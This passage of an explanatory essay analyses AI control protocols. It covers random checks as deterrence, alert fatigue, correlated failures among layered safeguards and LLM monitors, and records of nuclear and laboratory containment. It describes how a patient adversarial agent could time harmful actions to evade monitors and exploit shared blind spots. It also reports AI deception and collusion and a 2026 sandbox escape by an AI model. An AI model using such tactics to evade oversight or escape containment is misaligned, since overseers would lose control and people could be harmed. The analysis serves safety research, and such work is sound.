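Which of these applies depends on whether the harm can be done in small pieces. An agent could steal money by rounding a million payments slightly in its own favour, and a limit on total losses would defend against this better than a more sensitive monitor. But the agent can't divide a serious flaw in the payment system into small pieces in the same way. When the harm requires at least one clearly abnormal action, the adversary can't lower D indefinitely, although it can still choose to take that action only once.

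### Why random checks deter

A sequential test accumulates evidence over many actions, and a single abnormal action provides almost none. The company then has to rely on making the action too risky to attempt. Inspection games model this kind of deterrence. In them, an inspector with limited resources decides when to check, and someone who would profit from breaking the rules decides when to break them.

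Suppose an agent gains 1 unit from a violation if nobody checks and loses 9 if somebody does. A check costs the company $100 and always prevents a harm that would cost $100,000. If the company always checks, the agent never violates, and the checks waste money. If the company therefore stops checking, the agent always violates. No fixed choice is stable for either side, and *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) notes that in the only equilibrium of such a game, checks and violations both happen with some probability.

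In this example the company checks 10% of the time, so the agent gains nothing on average from a violation (0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 9 = 0). The agent violates 0.1% of the time, so the average benefit of a check equals its $100 cost (0.1% of $100,000). If the agent's penalty were ten times as large, the company could cut its checks to about 1%, but the agent would still violate 0.1% of the time. Violations would fall if checks were cheaper.

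The company can do better if it commits to a rate in advance and the agent believes it. If the rate is above 10%, the agent expects to lose more from a violation than it gains, so a rational agent never commits one. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) extends this to an inspector with a fixed number of checks to spread over many periods. If the inspector can commit to random checks, the other side obeys the rules as long as some checks remain. A company should therefore never let an agent work out that the budget for this month's reviews has run out. The inspector normally doesn't know whether earlier violations went unnoticed, but its best plan in the equilibrium without commitment doesn't depend on this.

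The 10% figure applies only if a check always finds the violation and the agent has a lot to lose. If reviewers recognise only half of the harmful changes they read, the company has to check 20% of changes. If only one detection in ten leads to a halt, the agent's expected loss falls from 9 to 0.9, and the company has to check more than half of all changes. Deterrence is also weaker against a system that expects its developer to replace it next month whatever it does. An AI system also might not weigh gains and losses this way.

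### The patient adversary

Checks have to be unpredictable as well as frequent. Suppose that an attempt has a 0.1% chance of success on 999 occasions in a thousand and a 50% chance on the other, perhaps because the only engineer who knows the code is on holiday. The chance of detection is 10% every time. An adversary that makes an attempt on every occasion has a 1.5% chance of a breach before detection, but one that can recognise the favourable occasions and waits for them has an 83% chance. On average, the second adversary makes fewer than two attempts, and the company sees about a thousand occasions of perfect behaviour before each one.

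An adversary that waits in this way takes away most of the advantage the company gets from repetition. The company has no early failures to detect and no trend in the evidence, and it can't tell the adversary from an honest system by counting tasks. But the adversary has to know which occasions are favourable. If the company varies its reviews at random and keeps the schedule secret, the adversary has to guess, and a bad guess carries the usual chance of being caught. The adversary may also run out of time. A system that its developer will soon retire may never see a good occasion, and one that must act within a hundred tasks has only about a 10% chance of seeing one.

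### Ten thousand alerts a day

Every detection method also flags some honest behaviour. If a company's agents take ten million actions a day and the monitor wrongly flags 0.1% of the honest ones, it produces about 10,000 false alerts a day. If ten actions a day are harmful and the monitor flags all of them, only about one alert in a thousand points to a harmful action.

If each alert takes ten minutes to investigate, the company needs over 200 people working full time. Each investigates 48 alerts a day and comes across a real one about once every three weeks. It would be natural for them to start dismissing alerts after a glance, and for their managers to wonder whether the department is worth its cost.

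Suppose the company pays for only 1,000 investigations a day and chooses the alerts at random. Nine tenths of the detections then lead to no action. An alert that nobody reads has the same effect as one that somebody reads and ignores, so this is the same as r = 10%, and the chance of a breach rises from 1% to 9%.

Automatic halts save labour but require an even lower rate of false alerts. At 10,000 a day, one arrives every nine seconds, and a system that halted all the agents each time would get no work done. OpenAI's 30-minute rule is practical only because top-priority alerts are rare. Even at the moderate level, its monitor had raised only about 1,000 alerts in the five months to March, or seven a day, and many of those came from the company's own tests. Monitoring also uses computing power, which the company put in August at about 20% of what the monitored models use to run.

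Accumulating evidence across many actions can reduce false alarms with less loss of detection. By Lorden's formula, cutting false alarms from one per thousand actions to one per million only doubles the delay before detection. In the earlier Gaussian example, an alarm that judges each action by its own suspicion score had a 46% chance of catching a harmful action at the first rate and a 4% chance at the second. But accumulating evidence takes time, so it helps only against misconduct that needs many actions. Where one action could do irreversible harm, the company has to judge it before it takes effect and accept more false alarms, which is practical if only a small share of actions are that dangerous.

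Most developers will also adjust their monitors to interrupt honest work less often. According to IT Brief, OpenAI did this after it restored access to its long-running internal model with new, deliberately conservative controls. A less sensitive monitor can be safer if it raises fewer false alerts, because staff can then act on a larger share of its detections. Suppose a change lowers d from 10% to 8% and halves the number of false alerts, so that the same staff can act on one detection in five instead of one in ten. With s still at 0.1%, the chance of a breach falls from 9% to 6%.

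## When several safeguards fail together

Besides tuning its monitor, a company can add more safeguards so that harm requires all of them to fail. The main appeal of this approach, called defence in depth, is that independent safeguards rarely all fail at once. If two safeguards check every code change and each independently misses 1% of harmful changes, a harmful change gets past both 1% × 1% = 0.01% of the time. A third independent safeguard of the same quality lowers this to one in a million. In practice, safeguards tend to fail together, so the benefit is much smaller.

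The rule also applies only if each safeguard checks everything. In the coding example, the engineer reads only the changes that the monitoring model scores highest. If the model gives a harmful change a low score, the engineer never sees it. A harmful change therefore gets through if either of them makes a mistake, which happens about 2% of the time if each has a 1% miss rate. The engineer's review can keep harmless changes from being rejected, but it can't catch the harmful changes that the model misses. The examples below assume that every safeguard checks every change.

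### One cause, several failures

A nuclear reactor has more than one emergency generator so that the plant can survive the loss of one, but a flood can stop them all, as the tsunami did at Fukushima in 2011. Engineers call the failure of several safeguards from one shared cause a common-cause failure. In the 1970s nuclear engineers began to estimate its effect with the beta-factor model, which divides each safeguard's failures into two parts. A fraction β comes from causes that disable all the safeguards at once, and the rest are independent. If each safeguard fails with probability p, the chance that n of them all fail is approximately

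βp + ((1 − β)p)^n

With p at 1% and a tenth of failures shared, the results are as follows.

| Safeguards | Chance that all fail if failures are independent | Chance that all fail if a tenth are shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 2 | 0.01% | 0.108% |
| 3 | 0.0001% | 0.1001% |

The second safeguard still makes the protocol about nine times safer. A third lowers the probability of failure by only 7%, and adding more can't bring it below 0.1%. Most improvements to the individual safeguards also have little effect. Halving each safeguard's independent failures lowers the pair's failure probability from 0.108% to 0.102%, while halving their shared failures lowers it to 0.058%.

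For a control protocol, a shared cause might be a logging system that sends incomplete records to both monitors, or a manager who turns both off to meet a deadline. Nuclear engineers can estimate β from decades of equipment records, but AI developers have none comparable, so any β they use is mostly a guess.

### Cases that are hard for everyone

Safeguards can fail together even if they share no equipment, because some cases are hard for all of them. In 1985 Eckhardt and Lee described this mathematically for programs that separate teams write to the same specification. Each input x has a difficulty θ(x), the probability that a program from a randomly chosen team fails on it. If two teams work separately, both programs fail on that input with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all inputs gives

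E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The first term on the right is the product rule's prediction. The variance can't be negative, so joint failures are at least as common as the rule predicts. The actual and predicted rates are equal only if every input is equally hard.

Suppose a tenth of harmful changes are hard, and each safeguard misses 10% of those and none of the others. Each then misses 1% overall, so the product rule predicts that both will miss 0.01%. But both miss 1% of the hard changes, which is 0.1% of all harmful changes and ten times the prediction. The variance of the difficulty accounts for the extra 0.09%. A change that one safeguard has missed must be hard, so the other safeguard's chance of missing it is 10% instead of 1%.

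A third safeguard helps here, unlike in the beta-factor example, because it catches nine tenths of the hard changes that get past the first two. Extra safeguards stop helping only when every such safeguard would miss the remaining changes. If one harmful change in a thousand would get past every such safeguard, the miss rate can't fall below 0.1%, the same floor as in the beta-factor model.

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that all the teams work in the same way. Littlewood and Miller extended the model to teams that deliberately use different methods, so that inputs can be hard for one method and easy for another. If θ_A(x) and θ_B(x) are an input's difficulties under methods A and B, the chance of a joint failure is

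E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

If inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other, the covariance is negative and the pair does better than independent safeguards would. In the table, each safeguard again misses 10% of the changes in the tenth that is hard for it and none of the rest.

| Which changes are hard for each safeguard | Chance that both miss a harmful change |
|---|---|
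| The same tenth for both | 0.1% |
| Two unrelated tenths, which overlap by chance | 0.01% |
| Two tenths with no overlap | 0% |

A real pair of safeguards is unlikely to reach the last row, but using different methods can bring it closer. For instance, a model that reads code may miss a flaw spread over many files, while a tool that runs the program on random inputs is unaffected by how the code is laid out.

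In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, Ghanem (2026) applies the covariance formula to AI models that write code and AI models that check it. Two models trained on similar public code may tend to produce and overlook the same flaws, even if they come from different companies. An engineering standard that requires the checker to be technically, managerially and financially independent of the writer would not prevent this, since two independent organisations can license the same model.

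Ghanem instead proposes a direct measurement, in which testers compare how often the checker misses the writer's own flaws with how often it misses flaws from other sources. A ratio of 1 means the writer and checker fail independently, and a higher ratio means they share blind spots. Fixed-rule tools and mathematical proofs should lower the ratio for the kinds of flaw they cover. Ghanem acknowledges that nobody has yet measured the ratio across AI systems that build, defend and attack the same software.

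### An adversary that picks the hard cases

As with a single monitor, average miss rates work for estimating the risk from accidents, but an adversary that can recognise which changes are hard to catch will submit only those. If the same tenth of changes is hard for both safeguards, the pair misses 1% of this adversary's attempts, compared with an average of 0.1% and the 0.01% that the product rule predicts.

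Two safeguards that never missed the same change would together stop even an adversary that knew every weakness of each. But an adversary needs only one change that both miss, and it has every reason to look for one. Researchers have defeated several layers of AI safeguards at once, so shared weaknesses exist in practice. Ordinary tests may not reveal them, so developers who expect an adversary need to measure how often their safeguards miss the same change, using the hardest changes that testers can devise.

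### Twenty-seven versions of one program

By the mid-1980s, engineers were relying on separately written programs to make critical systems safer. In N-version programming, a computer runs several versions of a program and uses the majority answer. The Airbus A310 had two separately written programs to control its slats and flaps, and Swedish State Railways used a similar pair for signals around Gothenburg, which turned red if the programs disagreed.

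In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether programs written separately to the same specification fail independently. Working separately, 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program for a simple anti-missile system. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor, and it had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million more random tests and checked the results against another program that had already passed several million.

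Of the 27 programs, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests, and six of those never failed. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times the roughly 126 expected from their individual failure rates if failures were independent. At least three failed together on 704 tests, when fewer than one such test would be expected under independence. Eight programs failed together on two of the tests.

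About half of the faults involved two or more programs. Four students had compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers. Others checked whether three points lie on a straight line by looking for an angle of zero, and forgot that the angle could also be 180 degrees. In a preliminary analysis, every fault shared by several programs involved students from both universities, so being taught together doesn't explain such mistakes. Later analysis found that programs also failed together because of faults that looked unrelated and were in different parts of the code. This fits Eckhardt and Lee's model, which requires only that the same inputs be hard for different programmers.

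Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a pioneer of N-version programming, and several of his former students rejected the experiment, objecting that 200 acceptance tests were too few, that the problem was too small, and that students on a university course had not followed the proper method. Avizienis (1990), in *Software Fault Tolerance*, says that method includes requirements for diversity and rules that keep the teams apart. The critics also cited their own experiment with six programs, in which only one identical pair occurred among the 82 faults removed before acceptance.

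Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. They pointed out that the UCLA group had published no test of whether its programs failed independently, and that counting identical faults couldn't settle that question because different faults can cause failures on the same input. Their own programs had lower failure rates than those published for earlier UCLA experiments. They also cited a NASA study of 20 programs that reached the same conclusion. Its programmers used a method close to the one the critics recommended, and one of the critics took part in the analysis, so the result is hard to blame on careless students.

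Extra versions still reduced failures, and Knight and Leveson never claimed they were useless. In their data, a majority vote among three programs lowered the average failure rate from 0.07% to 0.004%, or about 18-fold. If the programs had failed independently, the reduction would have been more than 600-fold. In the NASA study, voting lowered the rate from 0.6% to 0.02%. A control protocol can do better than a majority vote because one alarm is enough to stop a harmful change, but it then has to deal with false alarms from every safeguard.

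### Programs written by AI

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of students. They combined five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages in 69 ways, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the 200 acceptance tests. In a million random tests, at least two programs failed on the same test 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

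Only 21 of the 48 programs failed any tests. These 21 form 210 pairs, and in 121 of those pairs both programs failed exactly the same tests, including 87 pairs from different agent systems. The most common mistake was in checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs used the circle that passes through all three points, although a smaller circle can sometimes contain them.

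Majority voting among three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Ron and colleagues regard this as the best evidence so far that the technique is useful with coding agents, but one very bad program accounts for more than half of the failures. Without it, the average for a single program would have been about 173, not far above the 131 for groups of three. Voting was good at overruling an unusually bad program but did little about the mistake that many programs shared.

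Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) ran a broader study, *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, covering 224 programming-contest problems, twelve models and five languages. They kept the programs that passed three basic tests and combined them by majority vote. Average reliability rose from 88% for one program to 90% for three and 91% for five, less than half the gain that independent failures would have allowed. When all the programs came from the same model, voting achieved about a quarter of the possible gain.

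Asking the models for unconventional solutions made almost no difference, and writing the programs in different languages made little. Programs that looked different often contained the same error. For one problem, 34 faulty programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most of the programs shared one mistaken approach. The programs were also more likely to fail together on extreme inputs, such as the largest permitted values, so combining them may offer less protection against rare events.

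No pair of models did better than the best model alone. The tasks were contest problems with exact specifications, and the twelve models did not include the largest available, so the figures may not apply to current systems doing ordinary work.

### Models that check other models

Monitors from different makers may still share blind spots. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. People would probably show some of this agreement too, because good multiple-choice questions contain tempting wrong answers. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did more accurate models.

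Nogueira and colleagues found instead that stronger models had more distinctive failures. The two studies measured different things, which may explain the conflict. Kim and colleagues asked whether two models that are both wrong give the same answer, while Nogueira and colleagues asked whether two programs fail on the same inputs more often than chance. The second question is more relevant to safeguards, because a harmful change that two monitors miss does the same damage whether or not they miss it for the same reason.

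Correlated errors reduce the value of a large panel. If k judges have an average error correlation of φ, a standard formula gives the number of independent judges they are worth:

k/(1 + (k − 1)φ)

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured a correlation of 0.39 among nine models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the majority view of 100 people counted as the right answer. By the formula, the nine models were equivalent to 2.2 independent judges, and adding more similar models could never raise that above 2.6. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and its best single model was right 71.8% of the time.

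All nine models agreed on 319 of the 1,000 items, and they were wrong on 29 of those. Sending every disagreement to a person would catch most of the errors, but that person would have to review 681 items. The task itself may be part of the problem, because the human judges also disagreed on many of the items.

In forecasting, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.77 among GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. By the same formula, three such forecasters are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones. The paper gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for people, which would make three people equivalent to between 1.9 and 2.5 independent forecasters. That range comes from earlier research, not from the same questions.

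Pairwise correlations can also understate the chance that every safeguard fails. For example, three safeguards might each miss 10% of harmful changes, with any two of them both missing 1%, as they would if they were independent. With these same pairwise figures, all three might miss the same 1%, or there might be no change that all three miss.

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that 67 models from 21 providers all failed together more often than their pairwise correlations predicted. All 67 were wrong on 17 of 330 mathematics questions, or 5.2%, while a statistical model fitted to those correlations predicted 2.3%. Choosing among the models' answers, by voting or any other method, could therefore be right on at most 94.8% of the questions. The shared 5.2% acts like the common-cause term in the beta-factor model. This figure is uncertain because it is based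 on only 17 questions, and a faulty answer key or marking program could have counted correct answers to some of them as wrong for every model.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, separated the effect of correlation from that of accuracy. If two checkers have error rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, both are wrong with probability

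p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

The study used 15 models to judge whether statements were true, mostly through simple classifiers trained on the models' internal activity. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families instead of the same family lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false statements that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. Differences in accuracy between individual models mattered more than differences in family.

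Lowering the correlation removes a larger share of joint misses when the checkers have low error rates. At high error rates, the product p₁p₂ is large and limits how much lower correlation can help. If both checkers miss only 1%, the formula becomes 0.01% + ρ × 0.99%, and nearly all joint misses come from the correlation. The same fall in correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 would then cut joint misses by about 27%.

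Gorbett and colleagues also found a way to detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. Testers ask both models about two statements of which exactly one is true, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If both models accept both statements, they share an error. But the test misses the error if both models confidently accept the false statement and reject the true one, so finding no shared errors is only weak evidence that the models' errors are independent.

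All these studies measured ordinary mistakes on test questions or programming problems. They give good reason to doubt that monitors from different makers are independent, but they don't provide a value of β or ρ that a company could apply to deliberate attempts to cause harm.

### Seven techniques and seven ways to fail

The same problem arises for techniques that try to give AI systems good aims in the first place. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, note that ten techniques with a 10% chance of failure each would all fail together only once in ten billion times if they were independent. If they always failed together, the chance would still be 10%. To judge which is nearer the truth, the two philosophers and AI researchers examined seven techniques:

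- Learning from human feedback trains a model on people's ratings of its answers.
- Learning from AI feedback uses ratings from another model that follows written principles.
- Weak-to-strong generalisation trains a capable model under a less capable supervisor.
- Debate has two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge.
- Representation engineering finds and alters patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty.
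- Scientist AI is a proposed system that explains and predicts but pursues no goals.
- Iterated amplification has a person divide hard tasks into easier ones for AI systems, then trains a stronger system on the combined results.

They then reviewed the literature and judged whether each technique would be vulnerable under seven conditions:

- Cost: developers are unwilling to accept the expense or the loss of performance.
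- Capability: AI becomes extremely capable or improves in sudden jumps.
- Deception: models learn early in training to pretend to have good aims.
- Collusion: AI systems cooperate to defeat checks on one another.
- Spreading misconduct: narrow training, for example on insecure code, makes a model misbehave in many other areas.
- Evaluation: judging an answer is not much easier than producing it.
- Generalisation: a model behaves well in training but dangerously in new situations.

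In the table, "yes" means that they considered the technique vulnerable and "?" that they considered the matter unclear.

| Technique | Cost | Capability | Deception | Collusion | Spreading misconduct | Evaluation | Generalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | no | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| AI feedback | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Weak-to-strong | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
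| Debate | ? | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Representation engineering | no | no | yes | no | no | no | yes |
| Scientist AI | yes | ? | no | ? | no | no | no |
| Iterated amplification | yes | no | no | no | no | no | yes |

The three techniques that fit most easily into current training (human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalisation) share five vulnerabilities, so combining them may add little protection. Debate and representation engineering share only one, dangerous generalisation, which makes them a promising pair if developers can combine them. Scientist AI and iterated amplification have few vulnerabilities, but they cost so much that competing companies may not use them. Dangerous generalisation threatens every technique except Scientist AI, and Dung and Mai conclude that it deserves particular attention from researchers.

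They call the analysis exploratory, and some of its judgements are unsettled. They write in the text that iterated amplification may be prone to deception and collusion, but their table lists it as prone to neither. They also count extreme capability as a weakness of Scientist AI in the text, but mark this as unclear in the table.

A more basic limit of the table is that "yes" means only a non-negligible chance of failure. Suppose two techniques are vulnerable to a condition that has a 10% chance of occurring. If each then has a 10% chance of failing, both fail 0.1% of the time, as in the example with hard changes. If each is certain to fail, both fail 10% of the time. The table would look the same in either case, so readers can use it to look for possible shared failures but not to estimate how likely they are. Dung and Mai also leave out monitoring and safety tests, which they expect to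 be useful additions because these work so differently from the techniques in the table.

### What another layer still buys

If harm requires every safeguard to fail, the chance of harm can't exceed the failure rate of the best one. Adding a safeguard therefore can't increase the risk, as long as the existing ones work as well as before. In the beta-factor example with a tenth of failures shared, a single safeguard reaches a 50% chance of a breach after 69 independent attempts, and a pair after about 640. If their failures were fully independent, the pair would take about 6,900. The pair gives much less protection than the product rule implies, but the extra attempts needed could still give a company time to detect and stop an adversary.

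A second safeguard also turns some breaches into warnings. With one safeguard, every harmful change it misses does harm, and the company may learn of the weakness only from the damage. With two, for every harmful change that gets past both, about 16 get past only one, and each of those reveals a weakness the company can repair before a breach. To find these weaknesses, the company has to run both safeguards on every change and record each result, even when one has already blocked the change.

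People may become less careful when they know that another check will follow. If this doubled both miss rates to 2%, and a tenth of failures were still shared, the pair would miss 0.23% of harmful changes. That is about twice as many as before, but far fewer than the 1% that one careful safeguard would miss. Each safeguard in the pair would have to miss about 6.5% before the pair did worse than that single safeguard.

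A second safeguard's independence from the first can matter more than its accuracy. Suppose a company has a monitor that misses 1% of harmful changes and can add one of two others. One is another AI model that also misses 1%, and its errors have a correlation of 0.3 with the first monitor's. The other is a crude automatic test that misses 10%, but its errors are independent of the first monitor's. Adding the AI model reduces the combined miss rate to 0.31%, while adding the crude test reduces it to 0.1%. The crude test would be the better choice as long as it missed less than about 31% of harmful changes.

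## What the record of containment shows

Nuclear engineers and microbiologists relied on layered safeguards long before AI developers did, and they have decades of recorded failures. The record for AI is much shorter, and most of it dates from 2026.

### Core melts, predicted and observed

Engineers use probabilistic risk assessment to estimate how often a reactor's core will melt. They list the events that could start an accident, such as a loss of outside power, and the safeguards that would then have to fail. They multiply the probabilities along each path to a melt and add the results. Suppose a plant loses outside power once in 20 years, all its generators then fail one time in 1,000, and its staff then fail to restore power in time in one case in ten. This path contributes one core melt in 200,000 years.

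The *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), led by the nuclear engineer Norman Rasmussen for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, estimated an overall rate of about one meltdown per 20,000 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). By March 2011 the world's power reactors had run for about 14,500 reactor-years, so the predicted number of meltdowns was 0.7. There were five: one at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, one at Chernobyl in 1986 and three at Fukushima Daiichi in 2011. The actual rate was therefore about one per 2,900 reactor-years, seven times the predicted rate.

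If every reactor had matched the prediction and the meltdowns were independent, the chance of five or more would have been about one in 1,000. But the three at Fukushima had the same cause. Counting them as one accident lowers the rate to one in 4,800 and raises the chance of three or more accidents to 3.7%. The comparison is also somewhat unfair to Rasmussen, whose figures came from two American plants, because Chernobyl was a Soviet design without the strong containment building that Western reactors have.

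Advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency later set a target for existing plants of fewer than one melt per 10,000 reactor-years. At exactly that rate, the chance of three or more accidents by 2011 would have been 18%. The record is therefore compatible with the advisers' upper limit, but much less compatible with the lower rates that many assessments produce.

The estimated rate of meltdowns also depends on which events are counted. In *Global risk of radioactive fallout after major nuclear reactor accidents*, Lelieveld, Kunkel and Lawrence (2012) counted the four meltdowns at Chernobyl and Fukushima and rounded the result to one in 5,000 reactor-years, or about one every eleven years with 440 reactors in operation. Lists that include partial meltdowns at early reactors, such as Fermi 1 in Michigan in 1966, contain about a dozen events.

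### One wave at Fukushima

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut Fukushima Daiichi off from the electricity grid. The three running reactors shut down automatically and the emergency generators started, as designed. Less than an hour later a tsunami about 14 metres high hit the plant, where reactors 1 to 4 stood only 10 metres above the sea.

The water disabled most of the generators, many of the panels that distributed electricity, and the pumps that carried heat to the sea. At reactors 1 and 2 it also knocked out the batteries that powered the instruments, so the operators worked in the dark without knowing how much water covered the fuel. The cores of reactors 1, 2 and 3 melted over the next few days.

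Two generators for reactors 2 and 4 stood in a separate building and stayed dry, but they were useless because the water had flooded their electrical panels. One air-cooled generator at reactor 6 survived along with its panels, and the staff used it to keep reactors 5 and 6 cool. Putting generators in different places and cooling them in different ways therefore helped only where everything else they needed also stayed dry.

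In the beta-factor model, failures caused by the wave belong to the shared fraction, which extra generators in the same basement can't reduce. If a wave that floods everything comes once in 1,000 years and usually causes a core melt, the plant's core-melt rate can't be far below one in 1,000 years, however reliable its pipes and valves are. An assessment that leaves out such waves can underestimate that rate by a factor of a hundred, even if it is correct about every component.

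In 2008, engineers at TEPCO, the plant's owner, calculated that a tsunami could reach more than 15 metres at the site, but the company did not build defences against one that size. The commission that investigated for Japan's parliament concluded in 2012 that the disaster was man-made, caused by failures at the company and its regulators. The same managers were responsible for the sea wall, the generators and the panels, so management was also a common cause of failure.

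### What the accidents cost

*Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, 2017) estimates the cost of each of 175 nuclear incidents and accidents. Chernobyl and Fukushima together cost nearly five times as much as the other 173 combined. For events after Three Mile Island, the costs fit a Pareto distribution with an exponent between 0.5 and 0.6, so the tail is much heavier than in the earlier examples, where the exponent was 2.

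A Pareto distribution with an exponent below 1 has no finite average. Real accident costs must have some limit, but below that limit the average cost of past accidents is a poor guide to future costs, because the next very large accident can cost more than all the earlier ones combined. At an exponent of 0.55, ten times as many accidents typically cost about 66 times as much in total.

The same study found that the median cost of an accident fell by a factor of about 3.5 after Three Mile Island, even as this heavy tail appeared. Someone who judged the industry by its typical accident would have seen a clear improvement. Wheatley and colleagues estimated a 50% chance of another accident at least as costly as Fukushima within 60 to 150 years, without counting any safety gains made after it.

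### Whether old accidents predict new ones

Defenders of the lower predictions say that the reactors of 1979 and 1986 are a poor guide to today's, because the industry changed its plants and procedures after each accident. There is evidence for this kind of improvement, known as reliability growth. Eighteen months before the Three Mile Island accident, the same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where operators closed it in time. The staff at Three Mile Island did not hear about it. After the accident, American operators founded an institute to share such lessons. Wheatley and colleagues found that the rate of accidents costing over $20 million had fallen since the 1970s, and markedly after Chernobyl, to about three per 1,000 reactor-years.

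Raju (2016), in *Estimating the Frequency of Nuclear Accidents*, used Bayesian methods and found that the record rules out the industry's estimates with very high confidence, even after allowing for any reasonable variation in safety standards between periods and regions.

In *How Fukushima Dai-ichi core meltdown changed the probability of nuclear accidents?*, Rangel and Lévêque (2014) instead let the underlying risk change over time and gave recent years more weight. After Fukushima, their estimate of the risk of a core melt somewhere in the world in the following year rose tenfold. An estimate that one accident can raise that much was not very reliable beforehand, and it will presumably fall a long way again if a few decades pass without another core melt.

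The record since Fukushima is too short to settle the dispute. Reactors have run for roughly 6,000 reactor-years since then without a core melt. Even if the risk had stayed at one accident in 4,800 reactor-years, there would be a 29% chance of no core melts in that time. By the rule of three, showing that the rate is now below one in 20,000 would take 60,000 reactor-years without an accident. With 440 reactors, that is about 136 years.

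### Infections and escapes from laboratories

Microbiologists handle dangerous airborne pathogens in high-containment laboratories, which have filtered air, controlled entry and protective equipment. *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (Lipsitch and Inglesby, 2014) takes its failure rate from American laboratories that worked with closely regulated pathogens. Between 2004 and 2010, those laboratories reported four staff infections in about 2,044 laboratory-years, or 0.2% per laboratory-year.

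An infected worker does not always start an outbreak. For a new and easily transmissible strain of influenza, Lipsitch and Inglesby put the chance that one infection would spread widely at between 5% and 60%. That gives each laboratory a roughly 0.01% to 0.1% chance per year of starting a pandemic. The table shows how these risks accumulate if they stay constant and the laboratories are independent.

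| Laboratories and years | At least one infection | Pandemic, low estimate | Pandemic, high estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 laboratory, 1 year | 0.2% | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| 10 laboratories, 10 years | 18% | 1% | 10% |
| 42 laboratories, 10 years | 57% | 4% | 34% |
| 100 laboratories, 20 years | 98% | 18% | 86% |

The pandemic columns apply only to the few laboratories that work on such a strain. In *The unacceptable risks of a man-made pandemic*, Klotz and Sylvester (2012) counted 42 institutions working with live potential pandemic pathogens. Assuming each had a 0.3% chance of an escape per year, they calculated an 80% chance of at least one escape in less than 13 years.

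Ron Fouchier, a Dutch virologist whose influenza experiments had helped start the debate, rejected these figures. In *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* (2015), he objected that the American infections involved bacteria and a fungus, not viruses, and that laboratories like his took many additional precautions. He estimated that such work would start a pandemic less than once every 33 billion years.

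The objection about viruses is fair, but it changes the numbers very little. With no viral infections in 2,044 laboratory-years, the rule of three still allows a rate of up to 0.15% per laboratory-year, close to the 0.2% that Fouchier disputed. The rest of his reduction comes from multiplying the effects of precautions such as vaccination and quarantine as if they failed independently. No laboratory has a record long enough to test his resulting figure of one in 33 billion years.

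The reported rate may be too low because staff can miss infections or fail to report them. The American figures also cover only certain pathogens, and they treat a laboratory with three workers the same as one with fifty. *Laboratory-acquired infections and pathogen escapes worldwide between 2000 and 2021* (Blacksell et al., 2024) found published reports of 309 infections and 16 escapes. Nobody knows how many laboratory-years those reports cover, so they can't be used to calculate a rate.

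Some failures also go unnoticed for years. In 2015 the US Defense Department found that its Dugway laboratory in Utah had been sending live anthrax to other laboratories, at least 86 in all, for about a decade. Staff believed they had killed the bacteria with radiation. No recipient is known to have fallen ill, so the shipments drew no attention. The sealed rooms at Dugway could not prevent these releases because staff sent the bacteria out themselves.

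The SARS virus got out in a similar way. Within about a year of the end of the 2003 epidemic, researchers in Singapore, Taipei and Beijing caught the virus in laboratories. In Beijing, where staff had worked with virus they wrongly thought was dead, the infection spread outside the laboratory. Nine people fell ill and one died before health workers stopped the outbreak by tracing and isolating contacts. This last safeguard worked because SARS spreads mainly from people who are visibly ill, and it would work less well against influenza.

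### The AI incidents of 2026

AI developers usually test an agent in a sandbox, a computer environment meant to be isolated from other systems. According to Tech Newsday's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos model escapes test sandbox during testing* (2026), Claude Mythos Preview escaped one during an internal Anthropic test, and the researcher in charge found out from an unexpected email. The researchers had told the model to try to escape, but in incidents that came to light over the summer, agents acted against outside systems that nobody had meant them to touch.

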